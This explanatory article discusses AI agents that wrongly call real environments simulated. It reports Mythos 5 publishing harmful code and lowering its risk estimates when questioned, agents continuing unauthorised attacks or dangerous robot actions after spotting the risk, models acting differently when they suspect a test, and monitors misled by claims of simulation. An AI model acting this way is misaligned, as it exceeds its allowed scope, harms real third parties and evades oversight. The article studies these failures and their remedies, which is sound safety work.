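Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. It may have sincerely believed this, or it may have reached that conclusion because doing so let it continue the task.

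Some evidence suggests an honest mistake. The model mostly backed down when the output was unambiguous, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Its training may also have encouraged the belief. In about 0.025 per cent of training episodes, mostly tasks on mock websites and applications, it correctly reasoned that the environment was simulated and used this to excuse reckless or dishonest acts.

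Other results are hard to explain as a simple mistake. Researchers paused the transcript at different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after choosing its plan, the model answered that they might up to 88 per cent of the time. By the time it published the software, that figure was close to zero, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown. The model was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm when the researchers described the question as private (27 per cent, against 13 per cent otherwise).

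In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When asked why it was proceeding, it called this figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent. When it had admitted some risk, the same question led it to withdraw the admission in 56 per cent of cases and to stop or limit its actions in 7 per cent. Being asked why it is proceeding is no reason for a model to lower a sincere estimate of the risk.

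Anthropic also checked the model's activations for signs of unstated doubt. Of 234 actions that the model described as taking place in a simulation, 44 showed an internal signal that the surroundings were real. This is weak evidence, because the tool that turns activations into text can produce claims that the activations don't support.

The results favour biased reasoning over an innocent error, but they don't show that the model secretly knew the truth. The model should have stopped even if its lowest estimate of the risk was honest. If harming a real company counts as a loss of 1,000 and stopping as a loss of 1, even a 1 per cent chance of harm gives an expected loss of 10, ten times the loss from stopping.

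### Recognition without restraint

Correctly recognising the context prevents harm only if it changes what the agent does. Opus 4.7 usually believed that the company it was attacking was real, but it did not habitually ask who had given permission. When researchers asked it during the attack whether the company was real, it said yes 89 per cent of the time. Adding a record that showed a long-established business made almost no difference to how often it continued the attack. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut that rate from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero.

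Language models that control robots show the same gap. Alt (2026), in *SayDo*, gave six models harmless-sounding instructions in scenes with a hidden danger, such as two bottles that would release toxic gas if mixed. The models took the dangerous action in 14 per cent of episodes when they only said in a chat what a robot should do, and in 47 per cent when they controlled a simulated arm. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models. In 73 per cent of the unsafe episodes across all settings, the model had pointed out the danger before going ahead. One model planned to mix the chemicals and mention the gas in its report afterwards.

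Models can also refuse at first and then give in under pressure. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the danger in all but one of its 152 unsafe episodes, and in 116 of them it had first refused, then gave in after a simulated operator pushed back. Across the models, most reversals followed a simple reassurance with no new information. The two GPT models never gave in, but they left 19 to 28 per cent of harmless tasks unfinished.

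### Assuming that consequences are real

One remedy is to make the agent cautious by default, so that it doesn't first have to work out whether it is in a test. Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave, says "it's also prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real", as cheema quotes it. The rule follows because mistaking a real situation for a test can do more harm than the reverse, and an agent can rarely be 99.9 per cent sure that it is in a test.

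If Mythos 5 made an honest mistake, this rule could have prevented the harm. The model would not have needed to work out whether the internet was real, because even a small chance that it was would have been enough to stop it. If the model was rationalising, it could have found a reason to ignore the rule too, just as it reasoned that registering a throwaway account was not yet the harmful act. A model that rationalises needs training that rewards it for stopping, and limits that apply whatever it concludes.

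The experiments suggest that an instruction has less effect the longer the agent keeps working after reading it. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time when it had taken three more turns since. A rule that appears once at the start of a run of many hours may therefore have little effect by the end. Repeating the rule just before each consequential action would probably work better.

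A fresh copy of the model that has not worked on the plan could also judge the evidence at that point. It should see the actions and their results but not the agent's reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claims about a simulation, and about 50 per cent when it could not.

The wording of a boundary matters too. In August, Anthropic advised testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction applies whatever the model finds, but if the statement about access turns out to be false, it gives the model a reason to think that anything it can reach must be fake. A clear scope also keeps the default from blocking legitimate exercises, because the model can attack a named practice target and leave everything else alone.

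Training can also help. Some of Anthropic's training tasks are deliberately impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts this and stops. Anthropic left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and later called the omission a mistake. A version trained with a broader set of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

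The default matters outside hacking exercises too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, with minor effects.

### Would this make tests less informative?

A test is meant to predict how a model will behave in real use. If models get better at recognising tests, they may behave well only during tests. Each of the three open-weight models in Alt's study behaved unsafely less often when its reasoning suggested it suspected a test. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the rate of unsafe behaviour was 24 per cent when its reasoning suggested this suspicion and 39 per cent when it did not.

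Test results can also make a model look more harmful than it is. Anthropic recreated the capture-the-flag incidents in a simulation and found severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of runs with Mythos 5, 31 per cent with Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent with Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake, so the test may overstate how often they would do harm in a setting they believed was real. But it may also understate the danger, since Mythos 5 had called the real internet fake. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about why newer models behave better, which could be due to improved training or awareness of the test.

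Baek and colleagues propose another reason why bad behaviour in tests may be misleading. A model may misbehave when it suspects it is being tested because it expects researchers to find misbehaviour interesting. Models that they trained to be more eager to please became more sensitive to signs of a test, which fits this idea. But when they studied one model's activations, they could not separate eagerness to please from strategic deception.

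Assuming by default that consequences are real can distort tests of ability, because a model that refuses to attack a practice target in case it is real will seem less capable than it is. Evaluators can largely prevent this by stating clearly which targets are permitted. In tests of good behaviour, the default should make results more informative if the model truly follows it, because the model would then behave the same way whether or not it suspected a test. Researchers call this evaluation invariance. Better recognition of tests is harmless in a model with this property, but evaluators can confirm the property only by comparing the model's behaviour in tests and in real use.

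Williams and colleagues compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. Before releasing a new model, they take real conversations with an earlier one, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. After release, they check their predictions against what the new model did with real users. All three of their measures of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, their method predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. Tests made of deliberately difficult prompts covered only banned content, such as sexual material. On that content, those tests were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for their method.

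The method works less well for rare events and for agents that use tools. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. The researchers also underestimated one kind of misbehaviour by a factor of 21. In these cases, the model used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

In a test with coding agents, another language model imitated the responses of tools. When that model had access to the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the imitation for the real session 49.5 per cent of the time, close to what guessing would give. Without these resources, it did so 11.6 per cent of the time. Evaluators could use such imitations to study how an agent treats a production database without giving the agent access to a real one.
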